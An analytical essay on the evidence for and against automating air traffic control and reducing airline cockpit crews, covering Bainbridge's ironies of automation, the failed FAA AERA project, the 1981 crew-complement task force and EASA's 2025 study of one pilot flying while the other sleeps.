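Failures that no engineer predicted are easy to find. The National Research Council, in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), doubted that any analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach control center with a backhoe. It also described the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994. The autopilot had calculated how to level off assuming that both engines were at full power. The crew then simulated an engine failure, and the software kept using that calculation until the nose rose steeply and the aircraft went out of control.

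People also fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose half of air traffic controllers' accidents happen in such situations and half in routine ones, when someone is tired or mishears a pilot. Software that prevented every routine accident could have twice as many accidents as people in unforeseen situations and still match their overall record.

A designer can also make a situation survivable without foreseeing it. A train that loses contact with its control center can stop, whatever the cause. This works much less well for aircraft, which have to keep flying while someone or something finds a solution.

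People sometimes find remarkable solutions in an emergency. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines jet broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The plane broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. NASA engineers later developed software that steers an aircraft by its engines alone, and in 1995 a test crew used it to land an airliner. Automation could therefore repeat the technique, although people had to invent it first.

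Improvisation can also cause accidents. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, collision-avoidance equipment told one crew to climb and another to descend. A controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. Brooker (2007), in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, warned that future hazards could be as "messy" as this one. Opponents of automation who cite human improvisation, as pilots' unions do when they oppose single-pilot flight, therefore have to subtract the accidents it causes from those it prevents.

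The National Research Council considered air traffic controllers weak at noticing rare events, projecting flight paths forward in time and holding information in memory, and said they tend to see what they expect to see. It thought they could clearly outperform automation at problems that required creativity, provided they had accurate information that stayed in front of them.

### A left turn across traffic

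In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of what computers would struggle to take over. Frey and Osborne's *Future of Employment* quotes Levy and Murnane's doubt that anyone could discover "the set of rules" a driver follows when turning left against oncoming traffic. Within six years, Google was testing driverless cars on public roads, and Waymo's robotaxis now make such turns with nobody at the wheel. The turns are still difficult, and a Waymo engineer told Popular Science, in *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, that they are among the trickiest maneuvers in driving.

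Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write down the rules. Engineers got around the problem by having software learn from examples. As the sociologist Karen Levy (2021) points out, it now matters less whether a task is clearly definable and repeatable. The economist Daniel Susskind writes that colleagues who predict automation task by task have often underestimated what machines would do. A union may also be right that no one can write down everything a controller knows, but that no longer shows that a machine can't do the job.

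Suppliers may find it harder to demonstrate the safety of software that learns from examples, even as its abilities grow, because nobody wrote rules that it can be checked against line by line. Levy and Murnane were also asking whether computers could make a left turn at all, which is a different question from whether they could do so safely. The evidence that robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers comes from their record on particular streets.

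### Trains without drivers

Metros are the best precedent for removing staff from a vehicle full of passengers. Lille, in northern France, has run trains with no staff aboard since 1983. In 2012, Paris finished converting Line 1, which opened in 1900, to driverless trains, so a city can automate a railway it already has. Anyone who says that passengers can never be safe in a vehicle without a driver has to explain these decades of service.

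Engineers automated metro trains largely by keeping difficult situations off the track. No cars or pedestrians cross a metro tunnel, one operator controls all the trains, and on many lines, doors along the platform edge keep people off the rails. When something goes wrong, a train can usually stop and wait. People in a control center still watch the line, talk to passengers and send someone to a broken-down train. The platform doors also complicate any comparison of safety records between driverless lines and lines with drivers, because a line with drivers could have them too.

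A 2021 accident in Kuala Lumpur showed what can happen when one of these conditions fails. After a fault, an employee was manually driving an empty train on a normally automated line. He set off in the wrong direction and hit an automated train head-on, injuring more than 200 people. The automated train was operating as instructed, but the other train should not have been on its track.

How much a metro's record proves about another environment depends on how many of these conditions hold there. A car can usually stop, but it shares the street with people its operator doesn't control. A freight railway has crossings and trespassers. Airspace at cruising altitude is in some ways more like a metro than a street is, because aircraft need permission to enter it, report their positions and stay miles apart. But aircraft can't stop, storms can close their routes, and a pilot may be unable to follow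 an instruction. Metros are good evidence about other closed railways, weak evidence about cruising aircraft, and almost no evidence about a crowded approach to an airport in a thunderstorm.

### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied what happens when a machine runs a process and a person must take over if something goes wrong. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that proved too hard to automate. The operators then have to do the most difficult part of the job with the least practice.

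Operators are also supposed to notice when the machine fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators write down instrument readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more information.

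Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and may need more skill than usual.

Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they still have skills that their successors will never acquire. If an authority tests supervised software with today's controllers, it may therefore get a good result that does not last. If today's controllers catch 99 percent of the software's dangerous errors and the next generation catches 90 percent, accidents will rise tenfold.

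This is a strong argument against relying on a person as backup, but it applies much less to a system that needs no backup. Bainbridge stated that the relevant parts of her paper concerned operators who must take over. She thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers who couldn't provide one should not build the process unless the consequences of failure were acceptable. A supplier could accept all of her reasoning and conclude that nobody should depend on the controller in an emergency.

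Bainbridge's argument gives opponents of automation little reason to keep a controller in the room as a supervisor, because a supervisor who can't intervene effectively adds little safety. It supports having controllers direct traffic with help from computers more than it supports having them watch a screen. Her argument still applies to many systems that suppliers call fully automatic. The authority can check whether it applies to a particular system by asking the supplier what happens when the software stops. If someone is expected to take over, the supplier has to show that this person will still know how.

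### The promise to automate American airspace

Air traffic control has attracted such promises for more than 40 years. In 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan to modernize the whole system. The plan included Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, or AERA, which would detect and resolve conflicts between flight plans for the en route stretches, between the busy airspace around airports. Experts who reviewed the idea had concluded that existing equipment was good enough, and that engineers could design the system so that its failures would put no aircraft in danger.

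AERA was supposed to run on new computers and consoles called the Advanced Automation System. In *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a controller who writes the blog Get the Flick recalled hearing around 1985 that the system would replace half the country's controllers and leave the rest to "monitor" the traffic. He added that little had changed in his entire career.

In 1983, the FAA estimated that the Advanced Automation System would cost $2.5 billion and be complete in 1996. By 1992, the cost had doubled and the schedule had slipped by six years because the agency had underestimated the work, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992). By March 1994, the expected cost was $6.9 billion, and the FAA gave itself only a 50 percent chance of finishing by 1998 (Los Angeles Times, *Aviation Traffic System Update Costs Escalate*). That June, the FAA's administrator restructured the project, and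 the new en route consoles became a more modest replacement for the old ones (GAO, *Advanced Automation System*). The agency eventually declared $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion it had spent useless, according to the trade magazine Baseline.

Gary Nelson (2024), in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, recalls that the project ended despite a favorable cost-benefit analysis, which he had worked on as an engineer at the Mitre Corporation. But such an analysis depends on its cost estimate, and the FAA's estimate was badly wrong. The controllers' federation IFATCA, in *Back To The Future*, compares the claims made for AERA's most ambitious phase with those now made about artificial intelligence.

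The comparison is a reason an authority should trust a supplier's timetable less, but it is poor evidence about whether computers can keep aircraft apart. The project collapsed while the FAA was still trying to replace consoles and computers, so AERA never controlled live traffic on its own, and nobody learned how many accidents would have happened under it. Part of the research led to a working tool that warns en route controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, though the controllers decide what to do about them.

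### "Somewhere, sometime"

As the project was failing, members of a House subcommittee worried that automation would leave controllers unable to step in when equipment broke down. The FAA asked the National Research Council for an independent assessment. Its panel concluded in *Flight to the Future* (1997) that when the FAA introduces automation, it must assume that "somewhere, sometime, the system may fail", and must design for how people will respond.

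The panel had three reasons to distrust promises of reliability. An estimate such as 99.9 percent is the middle of a range, but people read it as a guarantee. Past systems had done much worse than promised, and one recent failure of a new voice communication system used up hundreds of years' worth of the downtime its specification allowed. And nobody can list every circumstance that might cause a well-designed system to fail.

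In its second report, the panel explained why recovery might become harder just as controllers needed it more. Safety after a failure depends on the time before aircraft come too close, minus the time controllers need to respond. Automation could let more aircraft into the same airspace, which shortens the time available. It could also leave controllers out of practice and less aware of the traffic, which lengthens the time they need. For example, controllers might now have three minutes and need one. With closer spacing and less practice, they might have two minutes and need two and a half.

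The panel also warned against planning around the median response. If controllers have only the median response time to act, about half will be too slow. The panel recommended research on how people respond to rare emergencies, including how to extrapolate from simulators, where people know an emergency might be coming.

The National Research Council panel therefore proposed a limit on automation, using a scale of ten levels that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level four, the computer suggests one action. At level five, it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level six, the person has a limited time to veto it. The panel accepted high levels for predictable, low-risk tasks, such as handing an aircraft over to the next controller. For riskier and less certain decisions, it recommended stopping at level four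 unless designers could prevent the loss of vigilance, skill and teamwork, and provide for recovery from failure.

This limit depends on both the premise that any system may fail and the panel's judgment that controllers were the best available backup. The premise alone is not enough, because a system with human controllers may fail too, and a second, independent computer might respond to a failure faster than a person could. The panel's judgment was reasonable in 1998, when safety after an equipment failure depended entirely on controllers and pilots, but better technology could make it wrong.

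The National Research Council recommended that recovery should not depend on skills that are likely to fade. Having controllers take over by hand is hard to reconcile with that recommendation unless they practice regularly. A supplier could meet it with software that spaces aircraft out when it detects a fault and a separate system that guides them to land. The supplier would still have to prove that these systems worked and that a severed power line would not disable both.

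### Unproven is not the same as dangerous

Opponents can point out that accidents are so rare that nobody could test such a system for long enough to prove it is as safe as controllers. Brooker describes an international design target of 1.5 fatal accidents from midair collisions per 100 million flying hours en route. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would require 200 million flying hours without such an accident.

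Aviation authorities have approved changes without that much testing by using mathematical models of collision risk. One such change cut the minimum vertical distance between aircraft above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Brooker explains that the models work when engineers change one or two quantities, such as a separation distance, and can measure how often large errors occur. These changes usually leave the work of pilots and controllers much as it was, but removing the controllers would change that work, so the usual models would not be enough.

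A shortage of test hours is a good reason for an authority to withhold approval, but it is not evidence that the system would cause more accidents than human controllers, because the shortage would be the same whether the software were ten times safer than they are or ten times more dangerous. Nobody verified the controllers' accident rate before they started work either, and authorities learned it only from decades of operation.

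The argument fails more clearly when people use it to demand that automation be perfect. In a 2020 post on automating air traffic control, NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, wrote that a machine's answer "needs to be correct, 100% of the time". A reader, Jonathan Hammond, asked whether anyone would claim that today's controllers or pilots are always correct. He pointed out that cross-checks and wide spacing protect aircraft when people make mistakes, and could also protect them when software does.

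### The dispute in 2026

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has made the stronger claim that automation can't replace controllers. In *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), it called eliminating human operators "simply not feasible in the overall aviation system". It cited Bainbridge and argued that people bring an adaptability and creativity that automation lacks. It also noted that earlier predictions that controllers would disappear had not come true.

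IFATCA would have stronger evidence for the narrower claim that no one has shown how to run busy airspace without controllers. Bainbridge's paper is about people who must take over from a machine, the failed predictions show that some proponents were too optimistic, and nobody has measured how often controllers' creativity prevents accidents. IFATCA has a good case for its practical proposal that designers and controllers develop tools together so that the strengths of people and technology reinforce each other.

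In Aerospace America, Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, proposed that aircraft communicate with one another and keep themselves apart without a controller on the ground. People would still oversee the traffic as a whole. She argued that this will be the only solution for drones and air taxis in cities, where aircraft will meet too closely and quickly for a human to intervene.

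If Simpson is right about the speed, Bainbridge's reasoning also favors an automatic response. But that reasoning includes the option of not building the system, so the need for automation doesn't show that it will be safe. There is also no record of humans controlling thousands of air taxis over cities for the software to match. The fair comparison may be with other ways of traveling. Airliners do have a human record, but Simpson lists technologies that developers still have to supply for them, including a secure way for aircraft to share their positions where satellite navigation fails.

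Her proposal would also move authority from the ground into the aircraft. In 1998 the National Research Council opposed a similar shift of authority to pilots because it might become unclear who was in charge. If every aircraft ran compatible software, there might be less confusion than if pilots negotiated with each other, but the system would still have to accommodate older aircraft and faulty equipment.

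Official American policy is more cautious. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's May 2025 modernization plan replaces old equipment and tries to end the shortage of air traffic controllers. The government aims to complete the plan in 2028, and the FAA plans to hire at least 8,900 new controllers through that year. Simpson objects that the plan doesn't go far enough.

European policy is more ambitious about automation but still includes people. The 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, the EU's program for modernizing air traffic management, sets a goal of a highly automated system by 2045. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency proposed its first detailed guidance on AI, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. IFATCA fears that controllers will end up monitoring machines even if full automation never comes. Bainbridge's argument applies most directly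 to that arrangement, so European authorities need better evidence about how well supervisors keep their skills than they would if controllers kept directing traffic themselves.

Current trials won't supply that evidence. At Heathrow and Singapore's Changi Airport, an AI system called Aimee has monitored aircraft on the ground and warned controllers about possible conflicts. Scientific American reports that Aimee might someday make decisions itself. A record of useful warnings would not show how well controllers could resolve conflicts after ten years of watching Aimee resolve them.

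### Evidence short of an impossibility proof

An opponent can give an authority a good reason to refuse automation, without proving it impossible, by naming a task that no candidate system can perform. For example, a private pilot who isn't trained to fly in cloud may enter it and become frightened and lost. A controller may then have to calm him down, work out his position from what he says and guide him to an airport. The union could write down the task, define success and invite every supplier to try it in a simulator.

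If every supplier failed, the union would have shown that no available system can replace controllers wherever such pilots fly. This result would not apply to high-altitude airspace, which those pilots seldom enter. Suppliers could also try to remove the task, as metro engineers did with many others, perhaps by fitting small aircraft with an automatic landing system. The union would then have to show that enough aircraft would still lack one.

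A measured gap between people and software would be stronger evidence. Suppose controllers and the supplier's software face the same 200 simulated emergencies, and the controllers fail to prevent an accident in 4 while the software fails in 20. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If such an emergency occurs once in a million hours of control, the software would have one accident per ten million hours from these emergencies alone, which equals the controllers' rate from all causes. The software could match their record only if it never had any other kind of accident.

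The supplier could fairly object that the controllers knew an emergency was coming, so the authority should mix a few emergencies into long, uneventful simulated shifts. The union would also have to support its estimate of how often these emergencies happen, because the same gap would hardly matter if they occurred only once in a hundred million hours.

The most general evidence would be a failure that recurs across designs. If three suppliers used different sensors, training data and methods, and all three systems lost track of aircraft when a storm forced a dozen of them off their routes at once, the union would have reason to think that the task itself is hard for present technology, and not that one company wrote bad software. It should first check that the systems don't share a component, such as a weather feed, which a supplier could replace.

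Even a failure common to all present designs may disappear when engineers change their methods, as they did with the left turn. The union should therefore say what result would end its objection. If a fourth supplier's software handled 500 varied, realistic storms in a row, its failure rate in such storms would very probably be below 0.6 percent. The union would then have to show that controllers fail even less often, or drop its objection.

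## What have the decisions on airline cockpit crews shown?

Airlines have already removed the flight engineer from the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone for hours while the other sleeps. Pilots' unions have opposed both changes. When the first dispute reached the U.S. president in 1981, airlines had been flying some jets with two-pilot crews for about fifteen years. Nobody has a comparable record of flying large airliners with one pilot at the controls.

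### The third person in the cockpit

A flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As automation took over much of this work, manufacturers designed more jets to be flown by two pilots. In August 1980, the FAA approved the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two, and the pilots' union ALPA objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, President Reagan appointed a task force after an agreement with the union averted a walkout.

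A presidential task force of three members, from industry, NASA and the Air Force, had 120 days to complete its work. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), it concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

Federal rules required the manufacturer to prove that its proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation. This standard is weaker than equivalence, because two people may be sufficient even if three would be safer. Most advocates of a third crew member did not call two-person crews unsafe, but said a third person added a margin of safety by sharing the work at busy moments, looking out for other aircraft and helping if a pilot fell ill. They also complained that the FAA had relied on test pilots instead of ordinary airline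 pilots, and had not put crews of two and three through the same simulated flights. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

Both sides cited accident statistics. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews had the better record. A critic at Western Airlines replied that Boeing had not used the official investigators' findings to decide which accidents involved the crew, and that using them gave three-person crews the better record. The FAA compared the DC-9, which had a crew of two, with the Boeing 727, which had a crew of three, and found two-person crews just as safe. The flight engineers' association answered that DC-9 crews broke air traffic rules more often.

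These comparisons could not isolate the effect of crew size because it varied with aircraft type. The 727 had three engines and the DC-9 two, and airlines did not assign them to routes at random. A 1969 study by United Air Lines and ALPA came closer to measuring what the third crew member did. It claimed, based on the observations of Boeing 737 pilots, that the third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and missed procedures than either pilot. But it did not show how many of these would otherwise have led to accidents.

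McLucas and colleagues complained that federal records were scattered and incomplete, and compiled their own data. They judged the record of two-person crews to be at least as good as that of three-person crews. In 1980, U.S. airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident, and aircraft with two-person crews made about 42 percent of departures, or about 1.7 million flights. By the rule of three, having no fatal accidents in that many flights rules out only fatal accident rates above about one per 560,000 flights, so the older record of two-person jets mattered more than that single year.

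That older record also affected who bore the burden of proof. Airlines had flown earlier DC-9s with two people since the mid-1960s, so ALPA was in effect asking the government to add someone to the crew, and it was reasonable to ask what the extra person would contribute. The task force had a weaker basis for judging the Boeing 757 and 767, which it knew from documents, cockpit mockups and simulator demonstrations. It said only that two people could "potentially" fly them safely, and left the decision to the certification process.

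### What the later record can show

Two pilots are now the normal crew on large airliners. ALPA, the union that once wanted a third crew member, says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that two experienced, well-rested pilots are "undoubtedly the most important safety feature" of an airliner. It also says pilots have contributed to the safest period in the history of commercial passenger aviation.

McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not. A proponent of smaller crews may conclude that ALPA simply defends whatever crew it has. But ALPA had conceded in 1981 that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary, so it could have changed its position because the evidence changed.

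The later safety record shows that two people can fly large jets safely, but it doesn't show that removing the flight engineer did no harm. Aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same years. If those improvements had cut accidents by 80 percent and the loss of the engineer had raised them by 10 percent, accidents would still have fallen by 78 percent. To isolate the effect of the removal, investigators would have to determine which later accidents a third crew member would probably have prevented, and which earlier ones a third crew member helped to cause.

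The change from three people to two is also a poor guide to the change from two to one, because removing the engineer still left a second pilot who could take over from the first and check their work. Suppose each pilot independently has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing during a flight. Two pilots would both collapse once in a trillion flights, while a single pilot would collapse once in a million, leaving nobody on board to fly the aircraft.

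### One pilot awake

The manufacturers' first proposal, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), is less drastic. Two pilots take off and land together, but during cruise one flies while the other sleeps. A solo segment would last two to two and a half hours and could begin only if the autopilot was on, no important system had failed and no bad weather lay ahead. If the work became too much for one person, the flying pilot would wake the other.

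Airlines would use eMCO to carry fewer pilots on long flights. The 1981 task force had accepted two-person crews on such flights only if airlines provided relief crews, for example when a flight lasted more than eight hours. The new proposal would weaken that condition.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether eMCO could be as safe as ordinary flying with two pilots (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

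European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, a practice called controlled rest. The pilot should then wait another 20 minutes before taking control, to recover from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other pilot may therefore already be in sole charge for 65 minutes. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would roughly double that time and make it a planned part of the flight. A fair test has to compare eMCO with current practice, including controlled rest, rather than with two pilots who are always alert. A danger that exists in both arrangements counts against eMCO only to the extent that eMCO makes it more frequent or more serious.

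### An engine fire after a nap

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested solo segments in an Airbus A320 simulator. They planned for ten crews to fly two sessions each, but recruitment was difficult, so only five crews (ten pilots) flew one session each. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep.

Two crews completed a 150-minute solo segment. An engine caught fire 40 minutes after the segment ended, when the second pilot had been awake for about an hour. For the other three crews, news that the destination airport had closed interrupted the segment after 67 minutes. The captain woke the first officer, and the same fire broke out three minutes after the news.

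| Average time from the start of the fire | Segment completed (2 crews) | Segment interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Released the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Cleared the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The interrupted crews were about as fast at the urgent steps as the other crews. They took longer to clear the warning, but that step is not urgent, and one crew that took 11 minutes accounts for much of the difference. Zon and Roelen therefore reported no difference in performance.

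A proponent can cite this as weak evidence that a pilot who has just woken up can help in an emergency. In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act and the captain did both jobs. With one such case in three, the true share of such crews could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent. Fischer and colleagues ran no statistical tests on so few crews.

The experiment also did not test a fire that breaks out while one pilot is asleep, because the first officers had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began. It had no ordinary two-pilot crew for comparison, since every crew had flown a solo segment. A NASA and FAA study that Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes did include such a crew among its three configurations.

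This experiment's findings against eMCO are just as uncertain. Four of the five pilots who flew alone reported high levels of fatigue, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They had hardly slept the night before, and the experiment's rules forbade the coffee and snacks they would normally use to stay awake. Because there was no comparison crew that stayed together, nobody can tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

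In September 2024, researchers ran a second experiment, which EASA presents as a qualitative assessment, in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. One pilot, alone in the cockpit during a medical emergency, made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. Complex failures gave some lone pilots a very heavy workload, though the workload varied widely. Pilots who ended the solo segment early, when they saw a medical problem developing, had less to cope with than those who waited.

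### Measured deficits and missing information

In both experiments, the pilots used the cockpits of today's aircraft. Manufacturers plan to add equipment for eMCO, so the researchers also needed to know what that equipment would do, but often they didn't. Manufacturers had given no details of the systems meant to help pilots hand over to each other, and Zon and Roelen write three times that the effectiveness of such systems therefore "cannot be estimated". Manufacturers had said that their aircraft would monitor the flying pilot, but not how they would do so or what the monitor could detect.

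A measured deficit is a finding that the new arrangement does worse than the baseline at some task. If the comparison was fair, the deficit is a reason to expect more accidents unless something else makes up for it. Missing information, like the shortage of test hours for air traffic control software, is not evidence of danger. The study contains some of each:

| Issue | Evidence of a deficit | What is missing |
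|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | In an earlier simulation, a second pilot noticed subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average, and the sensors reviewed were less reliable than a colleague | The design and performance of the manufacturers' monitors |
| Cross-checking | A lone pilot's mistake about a diversion airport stood until the other pilot returned | How often this would happen, and which decisions new equipment could check |
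| Sleep inertia | Earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes | What a pilot who has just woken up can safely do |
| Handover | Crews said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted segment | How well new displays and briefings would help |
| Toilet breaks | Healthy people go a little more than two hours between breaks, on average, and a solo segment may last two and a half | Whether shorter segments would allow enough sleep |

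Incapacitation is the most serious of these problems. If cabin crew looked in every fifteen minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for 7.5 minutes on average, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Crew looking in briefly might also miss a pilot who was only confused, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Simons and Maher (2025) likewise found that sensors for detecting incapacitation were unavailable or not reliable enough, although Simons also worked on the EASA study. They added that data from today's long flights cannot predict how alert a pilot would stay alone.

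Measured against the baseline, the deficit from sleep inertia is smaller than it first appears, because the 20 minutes of recovery in the present guidance may already be too short if pilots can be impaired for 35 minutes after waking. But a pilot on controlled rest has slept for 45 minutes at most. The two who completed their segments in the A320 simulator slept for 99 minutes on average, some of it deep sleep. Pilots who rest that long would also be asleep for more of the flight, and so more likely to be asleep when something went wrong. Most participants in the A350 experiment also had trouble following the rule that a pilot who has just woken should wait before helping.

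A sudden loss of cabin pressure could be worse. At 35,000 feet, people stay clear-headed enough to act for about 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Better equipment might solve this problem too.

Designers could shorten the segment to deal with toilet breaks, but pilots would then get less sleep. Pilots in the A320 experiment took 14 minutes on average to fall asleep and had to be awake 20 minutes before the end, so a 90-minute segment would leave about 56 minutes for sleep.

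### Equivalent in every task, or overall?

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalence "can currently not be demonstrated". That conclusion is sound if the manufacturers bear the burden of proof, as they do when they ask EASA to change its rules. The manufacturers did not produce the information that the researchers needed, so they could not meet a burden of persuasion either. They had the opportunity to supply it, because Airbus, Dassault and Embraer belonged to the project's consultation group, alongside pilots' and controllers' associations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). A manufacturer may have good commercial reasons to keep an unfinished design secret, but it can't expect a regulator to give it credit for equipment that nobody outside the company has examined.

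Zon and Roelen went through about two dozen situations, from turbulence to a fuel leak, and asked what would have to replace the second pilot in each. For many of these situations, they wrote that equivalent safety required equipment or a procedure that could cross-check the lone pilot's actions. They did not estimate accident rates for eMCO or two-pilot operation, so the verdict does not mean that eMCO would cause more accidents.

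This is stricter than EASA's own definition of eMCO, which calls for an equivalent *overall* level of safety. By that standard, a manufacturer could offset worse cross-checking during cruise with an improvement elsewhere. For example, both pilots might be more alert for the landing if they had slept. The study could not determine whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested. In the A320 experiment, only one of the two pilots who slept through a full segment was clearly less tired than the colleague who had been flying. A manufacturer that wants to rely on this benefit will have to measure it.

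### The manufacturers' case

Before the study was complete, EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework* described the main European manufacturers as "confident that the objective in terms of safety is achievable". Each was preparing a safety case. Airbus called eMCO "an ambition for long haul flights" in the title of a 2022 presentation. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, list its design aims, which include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, limiting the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims address almost the same problems the EASA study identified, so the two sides largely agree on what a solution has to do. But Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that manufacturers had not explained how they would achieve these aims.

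The proposal has strengths. A second pilot stays on board, and the aircraft flies on autopilot at high altitude, where there is usually more time to respond than near the ground. Regulators already accept shorter periods with one pilot in charge. Some of the equipment also exists on small aircraft, which can now descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure or land themselves if the pilot collapses. Manufacturers still have to show that such systems would work on a large airliner and would detect a drowsy or confused pilot in time.

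The benefits of eMCO are less clear. Assuming that regulators would keep the present limits on pilots' working hours, Zon and Roelen expected equipment and training costs but no economic benefit from longer duty periods. If they are right, eMCO would bring little benefit to justify even a small added risk. Airlines would benefit more if eMCO let two pilots make flights that now need three, but pilots would then work longer days, and a study of fatigue under the present limits would not show whether that was safe.

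### How others read the finding

EASA summarized the result more cautiously than Zon and Roelen, saying only that equivalence could not be "sufficiently demonstrated". It noted that the research had limits and had assumed today's cockpits. A new cockpit could therefore lead to a different answer.

Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reported the result as a pause in research, although EASA had called for more. His quotation from EASA's conclusion also has "one-pilot crew operations" where EASA's page has "eMCO". This makes a finding about having one pilot at the controls during cruise look like a finding about having a single pilot for the whole flight.

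Roelen and van Droogenbroeck studied that second idea separately, and the evidence against it is stronger. They cite U.S. accident data from the 1980s with 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. In charter flights and similar services, there were 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all of them in aircraft with one pilot. Such counts of saves by a second pilot are rare. The data are less relevant to eMCO, in which the second pilot can be woken, and those charter aircraft lacked today's automatic landing systems. But Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that an airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly and land by itself.

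European pilots treated the finding as vindication. In FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*, the European Cockpit Association said the key finding "could not be clearer". Its technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, called eMCO commercially driven and said that new cockpit technology must "clearly and demonstrably improve safety". EASA had asked only for equivalent safety. The union may reasonably want more, but the EASA study doesn't support a stricter standard. As in the dispute over track inspection, the outcome could depend on whether automation must improve safety or only match it.

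The international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers went further in a paper for the UN's aviation agency. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) quotes the EASA conclusion and adds that the pilots' federation "concurs" that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which Zon and Roelen had not concluded. The federations also doubt that anyone could ever manage the risks well enough, a stronger claim than that nobody has yet shown how. Their argument about workload and the loss of a colleague's checks is a good reason to demand strong evidence. But they also say it is unclear how anyone could collect valid data on pilots who fly alone for long periods. If nobody can collect such data, the federations have no measurements to show that the risks are intolerable either.

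### What two-pilot flights could test

EASA had changed direction before the final report appeared. The 2025 edition of its European Plan for Aviation Safety, published that January, focuses rulemaking on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. EASA says it will consider new crew arrangements only if this "smart cockpit" is proven to improve safety in normal two-pilot operations.

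A cockpit with two pilots is a good place to test an incapacitation monitor, because researchers can compare what the monitor detects in one pilot with what the other pilot notices. In a survey for the EASA study, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe fatigue. At that rate, a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would have about 300 cases in five months. If the monitor detected all of them, its true miss rate for such cases would very probably be below 1 percent. Sudden collapses are much rarer, so manufacturers would have to test for those mainly in simulators.

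Two-pilot flights are less useful for measuring the effects of being alone. A pilot with a colleague to talk to may stay alert when a lone pilot would not, and the colleague will correct mistakes before anyone sees their consequences. Researchers could study these effects in a simulator by comparing crews with both pilots awake throughout, crews with a 45-minute controlled rest and crews with a full solo segment, all under the same conditions. They would need far more than five crews, and some of the emergencies would have to begin while a pilot was asleep.
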